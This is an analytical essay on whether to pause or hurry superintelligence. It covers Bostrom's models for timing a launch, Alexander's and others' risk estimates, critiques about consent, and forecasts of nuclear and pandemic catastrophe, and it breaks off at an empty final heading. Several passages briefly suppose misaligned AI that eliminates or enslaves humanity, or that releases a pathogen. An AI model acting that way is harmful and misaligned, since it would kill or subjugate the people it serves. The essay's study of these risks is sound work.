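Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land. He replies that everyone is about to face radical uncertainty anyway. Mowshowitz answers that if everybody must board some plane eventually, he would work on aeroplane safety first. He agrees that stasis cannot continue, and in 2023 he had no hope of preventing even OpenAI's next model. But he proposes building AI later and more safely, and Cowen's argument that the present cannot last does not show that this would be a mistake.

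The race with China is a better reason to hurry. Mowshowitz supposes, without endorsing the figures, a 50% chance that everyone dies if America builds advanced AI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it first. If those were the only options, building first might be the least bad choice. But he objects to making that choice while treating the 50% as undefined and therefore almost zero.

In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner agrees with Cowen that the stable present may be ending and that AI will probably do more good than harm, but he argues that "stasis" and "plunge" are not the only options. He compares the debate to the pandemic, when some people wanted permanent lockdown and others wanted to let the virus spread. The better course was to develop vaccines as fast as possible while people wore masks and kept their distance.

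He proposes a crash programme of AI alignment research, with budgets in the billions. Meanwhile, AI companies would let independent auditors test each powerful new model, and would hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until it passed safety checks.

Aschenbrenner also argues that people can do something useful about a change even if it is coming anyway. He recalls that in March 2020 the German health minister said covid was nothing to worry about, then about two days later said it was inevitable. Neither position required him to do anything. Aschenbrenner writes that covid was in some sense inevitable, but that there were still plenty of smart things to do about it.

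He doubts Cowen's agnosticism because about a year earlier Cowen had said that forecasts of imminent human-level AI made his head hurt, and then AI advanced rapidly. Many of the people who had predicted the advance were building the systems and were also worried about controlling them. Their correct prediction counts somewhat in their favour, but someone can be right about how capable AI will become and still be wrong about how dangerous it will be.

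Aschenbrenner is closer to Cowen than to the pessimists on whether a world without advanced AI is attainable. He thinks that America must beat China and that a halt would be unstable because chips and algorithms keep improving, though he allows that a temporary pause might become useful at some critical moment. He put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over twenty years. At that level it makes sense to keep building AI while funding safety research, but someone who puts the risk above 90% could not accept that plan.

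### Alexander's two estimates

In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander agrees with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that it would be "pretty depressing" if nobody ever tried to build AI, and people then died of something else a century or two later. But he argues that a good record with inventions like the printing press is no guide to AI, because losing that gamble once would end humanity. If humanity tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, a handful of people die in accidents and everyone else lives in safety and abundance. If it tries ten technologies like AI at the same odds, it has one chance in 1,024 of surviving them all.

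He estimated both risks in another 2023 essay, which summarized a debate about pausing AI among people who all thought AI was dangerous. He gave AI about a 20% chance of destroying the world. Without AI, he thought there was more than a 50% chance that within 100 years "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela".

He thought the most likely way to die would be through synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms. If people avoided that, he expected the world to become poorer and its institutions weaker through some combination of stagnation, rising totalitarianism, collapsing birth rates and "dysgenics", a supposed genetic decline in traits such as intelligence.

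Ordinarily he does not worry much about such things, because he thinks they would take a few generations to reach a crisis and he expects some new technology to change the situation first. The only candidates he knows of are AI and human genetic enhancement, and he considers enhancement even easier to ban than AI. His estimate of over 50% therefore applies to a world that bans both. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban AI and rely on enhancement, so their baseline is less bleak than his if governments would permit enhancement.

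Alexander says that he need not support acceleration just because 20% is smaller than 50%. He argues that short, carefully designed pauses could greatly improve the chance that AI goes well without adding much to the risk of social collapse. The decline he fears would build up over generations, much longer than the pauses he has in mind. A longer pause would need a separate calculation using his figures.

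He was willing to consider two kinds of pause. One would start just before AI becomes dangerous and last no longer than the lead over hostile countries allows. The other would last until a regulator is ready to vet new models. He would want a strong version if many countries joined and a weaker one otherwise.

A permanent pause would bring about the future he fears. A forecasting tool partly reassured him. It predicted that the technological singularity, when AI transforms everything, would arrive in 2040, and when he changed its settings to severely restrict everyone's computing power, the date moved only to 2070. But he also noted that California has effectively banned building houses without becoming a police state. Regulators might slow AI in the same unplanned way until civilisation had lost its ability to advance.

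Matthew Barnett, who had warned in the debate that a pause could become indefinite, replied that the comparison fails because a ban on AI cannot allow exceptions. A house built in Switzerland doesn't help someone in California, but an AI trained in Switzerland would defeat the ban. He also thought Alexander's prediction of decline was almost as extreme as the prediction of a clumsy worldwide ban on AI, so it made little sense to take one seriously and dismiss the other.

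Alexander's evidence for the decline was thin. One reader checked the articles he linked to and found none that showed progress reversing. One article was about progress slowing, and another was about the rising relative cost of services such as education, which has accompanied two centuries of growth. In the articles on birth rates and dysgenics, Alexander himself had argued that these were less threatening than some people believe. The criticism does not apply to his fear of engineered pandemics, but he never said how much of the 50% came from pandemics and how much from decline.

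The two estimates also cover different outcomes. The 20% is for the destruction of the world, while the figure of over 50% is for either death or serious decline. Unlike extinction, a decline like Venezuela's may be reversible. A fair comparison would include the lesser disasters in both estimates.

Alexander gave the missing estimates for AI in June 2026 in *My AI Opinions*, also on Astral Codex Ten. He defines a point of no return, after which humans could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given AI companies' present safety efforts, he estimates a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to eliminate humans. He would put the chance at 50% if the companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage.

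If humanity survives, he gives a further 30% chance that its potential is permanently curtailed by partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, or a nuclear war or engineered plague on the way to superintelligence. If the 30% applies to the 80% of cases in which humanity survives, the total chance of extinction or permanently curtailed potential is 44%. This total covers outcomes much closer to "dead or careening towards Venezuela" than the 20% did, although permanent loss is still worse than a decline that might be reversible. Most of the gap between his two 2023 figures may therefore come from which outcomes he counted.

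The 2026 essay also gives some idea of how much extra time might help. Alexander thinks the risk of doom would be 20 percentage points lower with a very good alignment team that had years to work and plenty of computing power than with a mediocre team rushed by its company. But he gives only a 15% chance that negotiations with China would produce a well-designed pause, even if the United States decided today that it wanted one.

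## The argument that everyone now alive dies without superintelligence

Alexander's fear of decline depends on a forecast that may be wrong, but Bostrom's argument from mortality does not depend on one. In his 2026 working paper, Bostrom replies to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". The 170,000 deaths a day he counts, about 62 million a year, would continue even in a world at peace. He therefore calls building superintelligence and forgoing it "different risky trajectories", and compares building it to surgery for a fatal condition, which is ordinary mortality.

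The paper argues only from the person-affecting view. When a reader questioned this choice on a forum where the paper appeared, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the view is correct or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some weight alongside other moral views, and he wants to know what it implies.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom's 97% threshold comes from his simplest model, which compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. In this model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence, which is roughly the gap between world life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch they have 1,400 years, based on the yearly risk of death of a healthy young adult in a rich country, about 0.07% (1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,400).

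His general version also allows for how good life is. If x is the chance that a launch kills everybody at once, launching is worthwhile when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). The weights q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If they are equal, the threshold is 97.1%. It rises to 98.6% if life afterwards is twice as good, and to 99.7% if it is ten times as good.

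The threshold is much lower if superintelligence advances medicine less. Suppose it raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60. Launching is then worthwhile only if the risk is below 33%, or below 67% if life also becomes twice as good.

These break-even points are far above an acceptable level of risk. If launching had a 96% chance of killing everyone that day, it would still raise average remaining life from 40 years to 56, but only because people would live about 1,400 years on average in the other 4% of cases.

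Background risk to civilisation hardly affects the threshold, because nearly all of the 2.5% is ordinary death from disease and old age. If civilisation also faced a 0.1% yearly chance of destruction, m₀ would rise only to 2.6%. Proving that the world without AI was perfectly safe from war and pandemics would therefore barely weaken this argument.

### How long to wait

Most people who oppose launching now would like to launch later, when it is safer. Bostrom's second model lets them wait. He assumes that safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion every year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. If p₀ is the risk today and r is the continuous rate at which it falls, the delay that gives the longest average life is

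t = (1/r) × ln[ p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

Under the formula, another year of waiting improves the odds of a successful launch, but about one person in forty dies during that year. Waiting is worthwhile until the yearly improvement no longer makes up for those deaths. The yearly loss from waiting was 25 times smaller when delay was weighed against a 0.1% annual background risk to civilisation, so people who count only the living stop waiting much sooner.

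The best delays also end while the risk is still high. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, whatever it was to begin with. From a starting risk of 50%, that takes 9.4 years. If research cuts the risk by only 5% a year, the formula gives a delay of 8.8 years and a launch at a risk of 32%, with an average remaining life of 774 years. At that rate, waiting until the risk was down to 1% would take 76 years, and average remaining life would be only about 240 years, because most people now alive would have died in the meantime.

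Very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch, because fast progress soon finishes the work and slow progress leaves little to wait for. Raising the 1,400-year figure, which some readers called arbitrary, would hardly matter. If a successful launch meant that nobody ever died again, the 19% would rise only to about 19.2%, because once the reward is this large, all that matters is the chance of living to receive it.

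Bostrom then adds three complications. He discounts the future by 3% a year, so later years of life count for less. He assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. And he allows extra years to be worth less to someone who already has many, using a standard formula in which the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 1 − γ. He sets the curvature γ at 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. Without discounting, a life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, rather than 35 times. Someone with this preference would need about a 60% chance of winning to accept a gamble between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

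The table gives the best delay in each version of the model for five combinations of starting risk and yearly safety progress.

| Version of Bostrom's model | 50% risk, 1% progress | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 95% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 50% progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 3.9 years |
| With 3% discounting | 29.1 years | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years | 3.9 years |
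| With discounting, and life twice as good afterwards | None | None | 6.7 years | 12.8 years | 3.2 years |
| With all of these and diminishing value of extra years | 4.4 years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years | 3.6 years |

The complications make little difference when progress is fast, but they can change the best policy when it is slow. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best policy is to launch at once. It becomes waiting 29 years when Bostrom adds discounting, and launching at once again when he also doubles the quality of life after launch. He uses the doubling as an illustration and has no evidence for it, so in such cases the model can support nearly any policy.

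On the pessimists' assumptions, the model supports a long delay. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of 31.4 years for the simplest version. His table lists 14.3, which looks like a misprint. The delay is 93 years with discounting and 46 with all the complications. Soares wants thirty years to produce smarter researchers, and he could accept those figures even if he cared only about people now alive.

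However, he could not accept that in the simplest model, the wait ends after 31 years with everyone launching at a risk of 69%. The justification is that those still living would otherwise die within a few decades.

Bostrom writes in one copy of the paper that "it becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in another copy the wording is "becomes plausible". The weaker wording fits the tables better, because the best policy in them ranges from launching at once to waiting several centuries or never launching, depending on quantities that nobody has measured.

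### A short pause at the end

So far the model has assumed that safety research makes steady progress. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once developers had artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he does not sharply distinguish from superintelligence. Researchers could then test the real system, instead of only its weaker predecessors, and use its abilities to help with their work.

Bostrom therefore divides the research into phases. Before AGI, the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, then 25% a year for one year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. He keeps his assumptions about discounting, a better life and the diminishing value of extra years, and asks how long developers should hold back the finished system.

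The best pause often lasts between a few months and two years. If AGI is five years away and the ordinary rate of progress is 5% a year, the best pause is about nine months for a starting risk of 20%, 1.3 years for 50% and five years for 95%. If AGI is ten years away, the best pause is 1.3 years for every starting risk he considers from 50% to 99%.

The figure of 1.3 years recurs because the two periods of rapid progress end then. Bostrom chose the lengths of those periods, so the model can't be used to work out how long a real pause should be. It does show that if safety research has a productive burst after AGI arrives, people should wait for the burst to finish. Even after waiting, developers in the five-year example with a starting risk of 50% would launch at a risk of about 20%.

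If people could also hurry the arrival of AGI, Bostrom finds that they often should. He sums up the policy of getting AGI quickly and then pausing before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the same example, the best plan is to obtain AGI immediately and launch it 1.3 years later, 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed. The risk at launch is then about 26%, because researchers miss the five years of work they would have done before AGI arrived.

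Safety tests change the results only modestly. Bostrom assumes that a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. With tests this weak, the average pause in the five-year example lengthens from 1.3 to 3.2 years, and the average risk at launch falls from 20.2% to 17.3%. Better tests would presumably help more, if developers were willing to act on a bad result.

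The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it. Suppose AGI is available today, the risk is 80% and ordinary progress is 5% a year, so that the best pause is 6.3 years. If AI just short of AGI helped to spread biological weapons or set off wars, and the death rate doubled, the best pause would shrink to 2.6 years. If medicine had already cut the death rate to that of healthy young adults, it would grow to 18 years, or 34 with a lower discount rate. In Bostrom's example, if age-related decline fell by 90% within five years, people could wait fifty years for a safe launch with about as many deaths as in a ten-year wait today. He treats this as a variation on the main case and does not estimate its likelihood. Some critics accuse him of a false dichotomy between superintelligence and death.

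Bostrom says that this is not a policy recommendation, because no one can simply set the date for superintelligence. A pause might come too early and discredit a later one that was needed. It might drive the work into secret or military projects, or let better chips and algorithms accumulate, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. It might also become a permanent ban. He suggests that those in charge will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so it will suit each generation of leaders to wait another few decades.

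He is most comfortable with a pause in which a leading developer gives up some of its lead, since such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts the present lead at a few months, and many of the pauses in his tables last more than a year. Most of them would need rivals or governments to agree, and he thinks such arrangements can go wrong in more ways.

### Who gains and who loses from delay

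An average of 40 years conceals a conflict of interest. Take two people who face a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year. One is frail and can expect ten more years of life, and the other is young and can expect sixty. If we put their separate death rates into Bostrom's simplest timing formula, the frail person does best with a launch in about four months, while the young one does best with a launch in nearly thirteen years. (The formula assumes a constant death rate, which is unrealistic for any one person, but the direction of the difference would survive a better model.)

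Bostrom points out that poor or miserable people also have reason to prefer an early launch, since they would lose less if it failed and gain more if it succeeded. He argues that the many moral views that give extra weight to helping the worst off favour a shorter delay. He adds that the poor do not have more time to wait, because people in rich countries have more years left on average, even though populations in poor countries are younger.

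This argument assumes that the worst off would receive the benefits. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of a leading country might gain more than others, but he leaves such questions aside. Everyone bears the risk of a failed launch, so somebody who probably wouldn't get the treatment has much less reason to hurry than a rich, sick person who would get it first. Suppose a poor person has a one in ten chance of receiving rejuvenation after a successful launch, and otherwise lives for the usual 40 more years. On the simplest model, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 77%. With a one in a hundred chance, it falls to 25%.

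On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about seventy, but living far beyond seventy adds little. The old have already had most of what matters, so the risk of launching superintelligence would fall mainly on the young. Bostrom agrees that this would make the best delay significantly longer, but he rejects the view. He thinks people value old age less because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could remove.

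He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but much weaker evidence that they would value a fourth century of life as much as their first. The model depends on their valuing that fourth century highly.

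### Whether anyone should take the gamble

In a footnote, Bostrom explains that the risk in his models can also mean the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. One reader pointed out that the simplest model would then count a machine as an improvement even if it were certain to kill 97% of people, as long as the remaining 3% had a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The average life expectancy across everyone alive beforehand would rise from 40 years to 42.

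Bostrom replied that he never meant the simplest model to show that a 97% risk was acceptable, and that his later models take more into account. He added that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The reader answered that the later models have the same difficulty at lower levels of risk, because a model that supports launching at a 32% risk also supports killing 32% of people for certain so that the rest can live much longer. The reader argued that anybody who cares even slightly about later generations should prefer the killing, because the survivors could have children, whereas a failed launch would leave nobody. The reader concluded that if the killing is an atrocity, the gamble can hardly be better.

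One objection to this conclusion is that a lottery that gives everyone the same chance is fairer than a massacre of chosen victims, and people might reasonably agree to the lottery. But if the massacre also chose its victims by lot, the two would be the same for a person who cares only about his own survival. Either would then be monstrous only if it were done to people who had not agreed to it.

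Häggström's main complaint in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", which he thinks shows "a shockingly elitist mindset". He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a total ban, so he asks for the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He also expects that an ordinary person would refuse, in strong language, a thousand-year life offered in return for even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030. He cites no survey, and people accept some risk of death for much smaller rewards. But if he is right about what people want, anyone who launched superintelligence because of Bostrom's calculations would be overriding their wishes for their own supposed good.

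Bostrom had answered a similar point from a forum reader, who complained that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes. He said that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that somebody can still analyse the options to help her choose. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation. The comparison with surgery still fails, because a patient risks only her own life, while launching superintelligence would risk everybody's, including the lives of people who are young and healthy and people who said no.

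The comparison is also weak because Bostrom's heart patient expects to live for several months, while the average person in his model expects 40 years. The natural advice for a patient with 40 good years ahead and a surgeon who improves every year is to put the operation off. Delay is also the better choice in Bostrom's own tables for many starting levels of risk.

The same reader pointed out that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They want their children to be happy, they want the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom gives a separate answer to each wish:

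- **Children.** Concern for children and grandchildren favours a longer delay, but concern for ageing parents favours a shorter one. In the paper he suggests that the two roughly cancel out.
- **The end of the world.** He accepts that people have this preference, and says it belongs to the impersonal analysis that he "(lamely)" set aside.
- **An understandable world.** He thinks AI might help by explaining things better, and notes that most people already use devices they do not understand.

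The second answer concedes the most. If people now alive want humanity to continue, an analysis of their interests cannot exclude that wish merely because it concerns the future. Even a weak preference of this kind changes the result. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch for purely self-interested people is after 8.8 years, when the risk is 32%. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait nearly 22 years, and the risk at launch would be about 16%.

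The first answer is also doubtful. A father might take a desperate gamble to extend his own life but refuse to gamble with his daughter's at the same odds. His concern for his elderly mother does not override his refusal, because she might also refuse to gamble with her granddaughter's life.

Another forum reader asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. People who expected to live 25 more years could have accepted a 95% risk of extinction for a 5% chance of living 1,400 years, since this would have raised their average remaining lifespan from 25 years to 70. A few such gambles would almost certainly have ended humanity long ago. Few of us are likely to wish our ancestors had acted on the person-affecting view alone, though the example does not refute it.

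Death is also the worst possible result in the models. Bostrom notes that misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and infers that people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction. That follows only if the survivors' lives are worth living. Some critics fear permanent servitude, either to an AI or to the people who control it, and anyone who thinks this likely should accept less risk than Bostrom's thresholds allow.

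Häggström suspects that the restriction to existing people is a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom disown the recommendations as consequences of an assumption while readers remember that he seemed to favour haste. When the forum reader predicted that people would quote the paper this way, Bostrom said that this was plausible and that he had no particular talent for staying "on message". He is entitled to explore a moral view he does not hold, but the finding that launching at a 20% risk is optimal applies only to people who do not mind whether anybody comes after them.

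### If superintelligence does not bring rejuvenation

Bostrom's argument depends on superintelligence producing treatments for ageing, but they need not arrive immediately. If they took ten years to arrive after a successful launch, about a fifth of people now alive would die first, and the 97% threshold would fall only to 96%. The threshold also stays high if there is substantial doubt that the treatments would arrive at all. On the simplest model, a one-in-ten chance of rejuvenation is enough to justify a 77% risk, as it is for the poor person who might be left out.

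The case is much weaker if ageing mostly can't be repaired. The table shows the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching, calculated with Bostrom's formulas, first for his figure of 1,400 years and then for his lower figure of 60. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Life expectancy rises to 1,400 years | Life expectancy rises to 60 years |
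|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 33% |
| 3% discounting | 44% | 15% |
| Life twice as good afterwards | 72% | 58% |
| Diminishing value of extra years (0.26) | 61% | 47% |

Discounting alone lowers the threshold from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are far enough in the future to count for little. In the right-hand column, the assumption that life becomes twice as good has the largest effect, raising the threshold from 15% to 58%. A person who expects twenty extra years of roughly the present quality should not accept risks nearly as high as those Bostrom's paper is known for.

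The best delay is also longer when the reward is smaller. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the simplest timing model gives a best delay of eight months for a reward of 1,400 years, but nearly eleven years for a reward of 60 years. If the risk starts at 50%, the same change in reward lengthens the delay from 9.4 to 19.5 years.

If superintelligence did not lengthen life, the highest acceptable risk would depend only on how much it improved the quality of life. On the simplest model, a doubling in quality would justify a risk of up to 50%, and without any improvement, no risk would be justified. The 170,000 deaths a day would happen with or without superintelligence, so they would no longer count against the baseline. A critic of the pessimists would have to argue instead that superintelligence would make ordinary lives much better, or that it would protect humanity from other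 catastrophes.

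## How likely catastrophe is from other causes

How much safer superintelligence could make humanity depends on how likely other catastrophes are. Estimates vary enormously, partly because they cover different events. Some are for human extinction, some for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and some for any epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Covid killed millions without threatening humanity's survival, so a high risk of epidemics does not imply a high risk of extinction.

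### What human history can rule out

The best-founded figure is for natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) reason from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly rate of natural extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had about one chance in a million of lasting this long, so they are almost certain that the true rate is lower. At 1 in 87,000, it would have had one chance in ten, so they think the true rate is probably below that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers this second bound to 1 in 870,000.

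Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors argue that humanity's long survival is evidence of a low extinction rate, even though only survivors can do this calculation. If extinction rates were high, the few species that survived to develop science would have done so unusually early, and would look back on a shorter history than ours. In their simplest model, correcting for this bias changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. The argument fails if a species always needs close to 200,000 years to develop science, but they find this implausible because biological and cultural change depends partly on chance.

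The two-million-year figure deserves less weight than the others. The genus survived, but the Neanderthals and several other human species in it did not.

Even a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the upper bound, adds up to only about 0.1% over a century, so natural extinction is a weak reason to hurry towards superintelligence. But the method works only for dangers that our ancestors also faced. No nuclear war has killed tens of millions of people in the 81 years since 1945, and the same calculation applied to that record rules out only yearly risks above about 3%. Estimates of human-made risks therefore have to rely on judgement.

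### Ord's table and the forecasting tournament

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives his personal estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He estimates 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks, and 1 in 50 for other human-made risks. He gives nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage 1 in 1,000 each. He gives natural pandemics 1 in 10,000, and all other natural causes combined another 1 in 10,000. His estimates for everything except AI add up to about 9% a century, or 0.09% a year.

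More than half of that 9% comes from the unforeseen risks and the catch-all category, for which Ord has no specific mechanism to examine. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that he intends his figures only to show the right order of magnitude. *Critical Review of The Precipice* questions even that, arguing that engineered pandemics and AI are not nearly as dangerous as Ord thinks.

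The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected forecasts from 169 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about half were experts on the risks and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in teams and revised their figures. The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

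The table gives median forecasts for the period up to 2100. The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, the AI figures from an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, and the disease figures from Bridget Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The experts in each row specialize in that risk, except in the last row, which covers all the experts.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
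|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All causes (a separate question) | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Both groups thought AI was more likely to cause extinction than nuclear weapons and disease combined. For catastrophes that most people would survive, the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were a greater risk than AI, while the specialists still ranked AI highest.

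Extinction is much less likely than catastrophe in every row because it is so hard to cause. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, a disaster would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. But humanity could survive a disaster and never recover, so the extinction column may leave out some existential catastrophes.

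The next table converts the estimates, excluding AI, into constant yearly rates. For the tournament, it adds the nuclear and disease rows. This is only a rough method, because medians from different groups of people do not strictly add.

| Who estimated it | What the estimate covers | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Extinction from natural causes (likely upper bound) | 0.001% |
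| Superforecasters | Extinction | 0.001% |
| Experts in the tournament | Extinction | 0.02% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 0.09% |
| Superforecasters | Death of over 10% of humanity | 0.08% |
| Experts in the tournament | Death of over 10% of humanity | 0.16% |

All of these are below the 0.35% a year that would make a thirty-year wait a bad choice for someone who puts the risk from AI at 10%. Alexander's figure of over 50% in a century is about 0.7% a year or more, but it includes serious decline as well as death.

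The superforecasters' extinction figure is less reliable than it looks. When asked separately about all causes, they gave a risk of 1%, about twice the sum of the causes in the table. Subtracting AI from that 1% leaves a risk of about 0.008% a year, seven times the figure from adding up the other causes in the table. They may have had other dangers in mind or chosen a round number.

It is also hard to say which group to trust. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Hadshar reports that those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. But superforecasters are a small community who have often discussed forecasts with one another, which may be why they predicted each other well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk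 Persuasion Tournament* later checked forecasts on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

### Nuclear war

In a large nuclear war, blast, fire and radiation would kill people in and around the targets. Burning cities might also send enough soot into the upper atmosphere to dim the sun, cool the planet and ruin harvests far from the fighting, an effect known as nuclear winter. Many forecasters in the tournament thought a war could not kill a tenth of humanity without either a severe nuclear winter or a very large number of weapons aimed at cities.

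In the largest survey of nuclear specialists, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5%, or about 0.25% a year, and the median superforecaster said 1%. A sample of the American public said 10%.

The experts spread the risk fairly evenly across several rivalries, with slightly more assigned to Russia and NATO. The median participant thought violent conflict between those two would triple the risk of nuclear catastrophe. The median expert also saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and an invasion would roughly double the risk. An attack to enforce a ban on superintelligence could start a similar conflict.

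In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill over 10% of humanity by 2050. In 2024, superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill ten million people, about 0.1% of humanity, by 2045. The smaller disaster should be at least as likely as the larger one, and the five extra years cannot explain the whole gap. The two groups were not the same people, and the tournament started four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when fear of nuclear war was widespread. Still, a forecast that can change this much in two years is a weak basis for a policy meant to last for decades.

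Forecasters disagree about the likelihood of nuclear war partly because they count different events. Some started from a base rate of zero, since no nuclear war has killed a tenth of humanity. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team found that this choice alone could change the estimate tenfold or more. Forecasters who gave higher estimates tended to put more weight on the close calls of the Cold War, but deciding which incidents were really close is a matter of judgment, and some may still be secret.

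Forecasters also disagreed about nuclear winter. Nobody has tested the models of it, and their results depend on how many weapons explode, where, and in what season. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Some also distrusted the research because many of the scientists who do it have campaigned for arms control.

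This dispute matters most for extinction. The nuclear experts in the tournament thought nuclear catastrophe was twice as likely as the superforecasters did, but extinction more than seven times as likely. The experts' medians imply that about one nuclear catastrophe in fifteen would end in extinction, while the superforecasters' medians imply about one in fifty-four. The institute suggests that the two groups may disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Forecasters who doubted that anything could kill everyone pointed out that most targets are in the northern hemisphere and that some people live on remote Pacific islands or Arctic tundra.

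A spread of opinion this wide is useful information, and a median hides it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study that set out to measure how far forecasters and specialists agree about nuclear use and escalation, because disagreement gives some idea of the uncertainty.

### Engineered pandemics

Building a nuclear arsenal takes a state, but because a virus copies itself, a small group or one careless laboratory could in principle start a pandemic that no one could contain. An engineered pathogen could also be more dangerous than any that evolution has produced.

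Forecasters have some history to use in estimating the risk of natural pandemics. Teams in the tournament usually estimated that a disease has killed more than 1% of humanity within five years about once every 300 years, which would mean a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Most then lowered that figure because of vaccines, antibiotics and better public health. The median estimate was 3.63% among superforecasters and 8.14% among biological experts.

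Nobody has a comparable record for engineered pathogens. Williams reports that the forecasters disagreed about how hard it is to make a virus that is both lethal and contagious enough, and about whether anyone who had one would use it. States have little use for a weapon they cannot aim, but that would not deter a terrorist group that wanted to kill indiscriminately. Most of the forecasting teams expected technology to make such weapons available to more people.

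The tournament's forecasts for 2100 given above differ most on extinction from engineered pathogens, which the biological experts thought a hundred times as likely as the superforecasters did. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the gold standard for forecasts of biological catastrophe, but warns that they may be wrong. It is a weak standard, because only seven biological experts answered the final survey and the organisers had recruited some of the experts for their interest in existential risk. The organisers also kept these questions out of the debates, fearing that detailed arguments would inspire someone to do harm, so the participants never had to defend these numbers to one another.

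The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks by states or anyone else that would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero. The superforecasters expected about 0.19 such attacks, yet they were the group that thought extinction very unlikely. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular events. She also suggests that the experts may have been thinking of routes the questions left out, such as an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen.

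### Whether new technology must raise the risk

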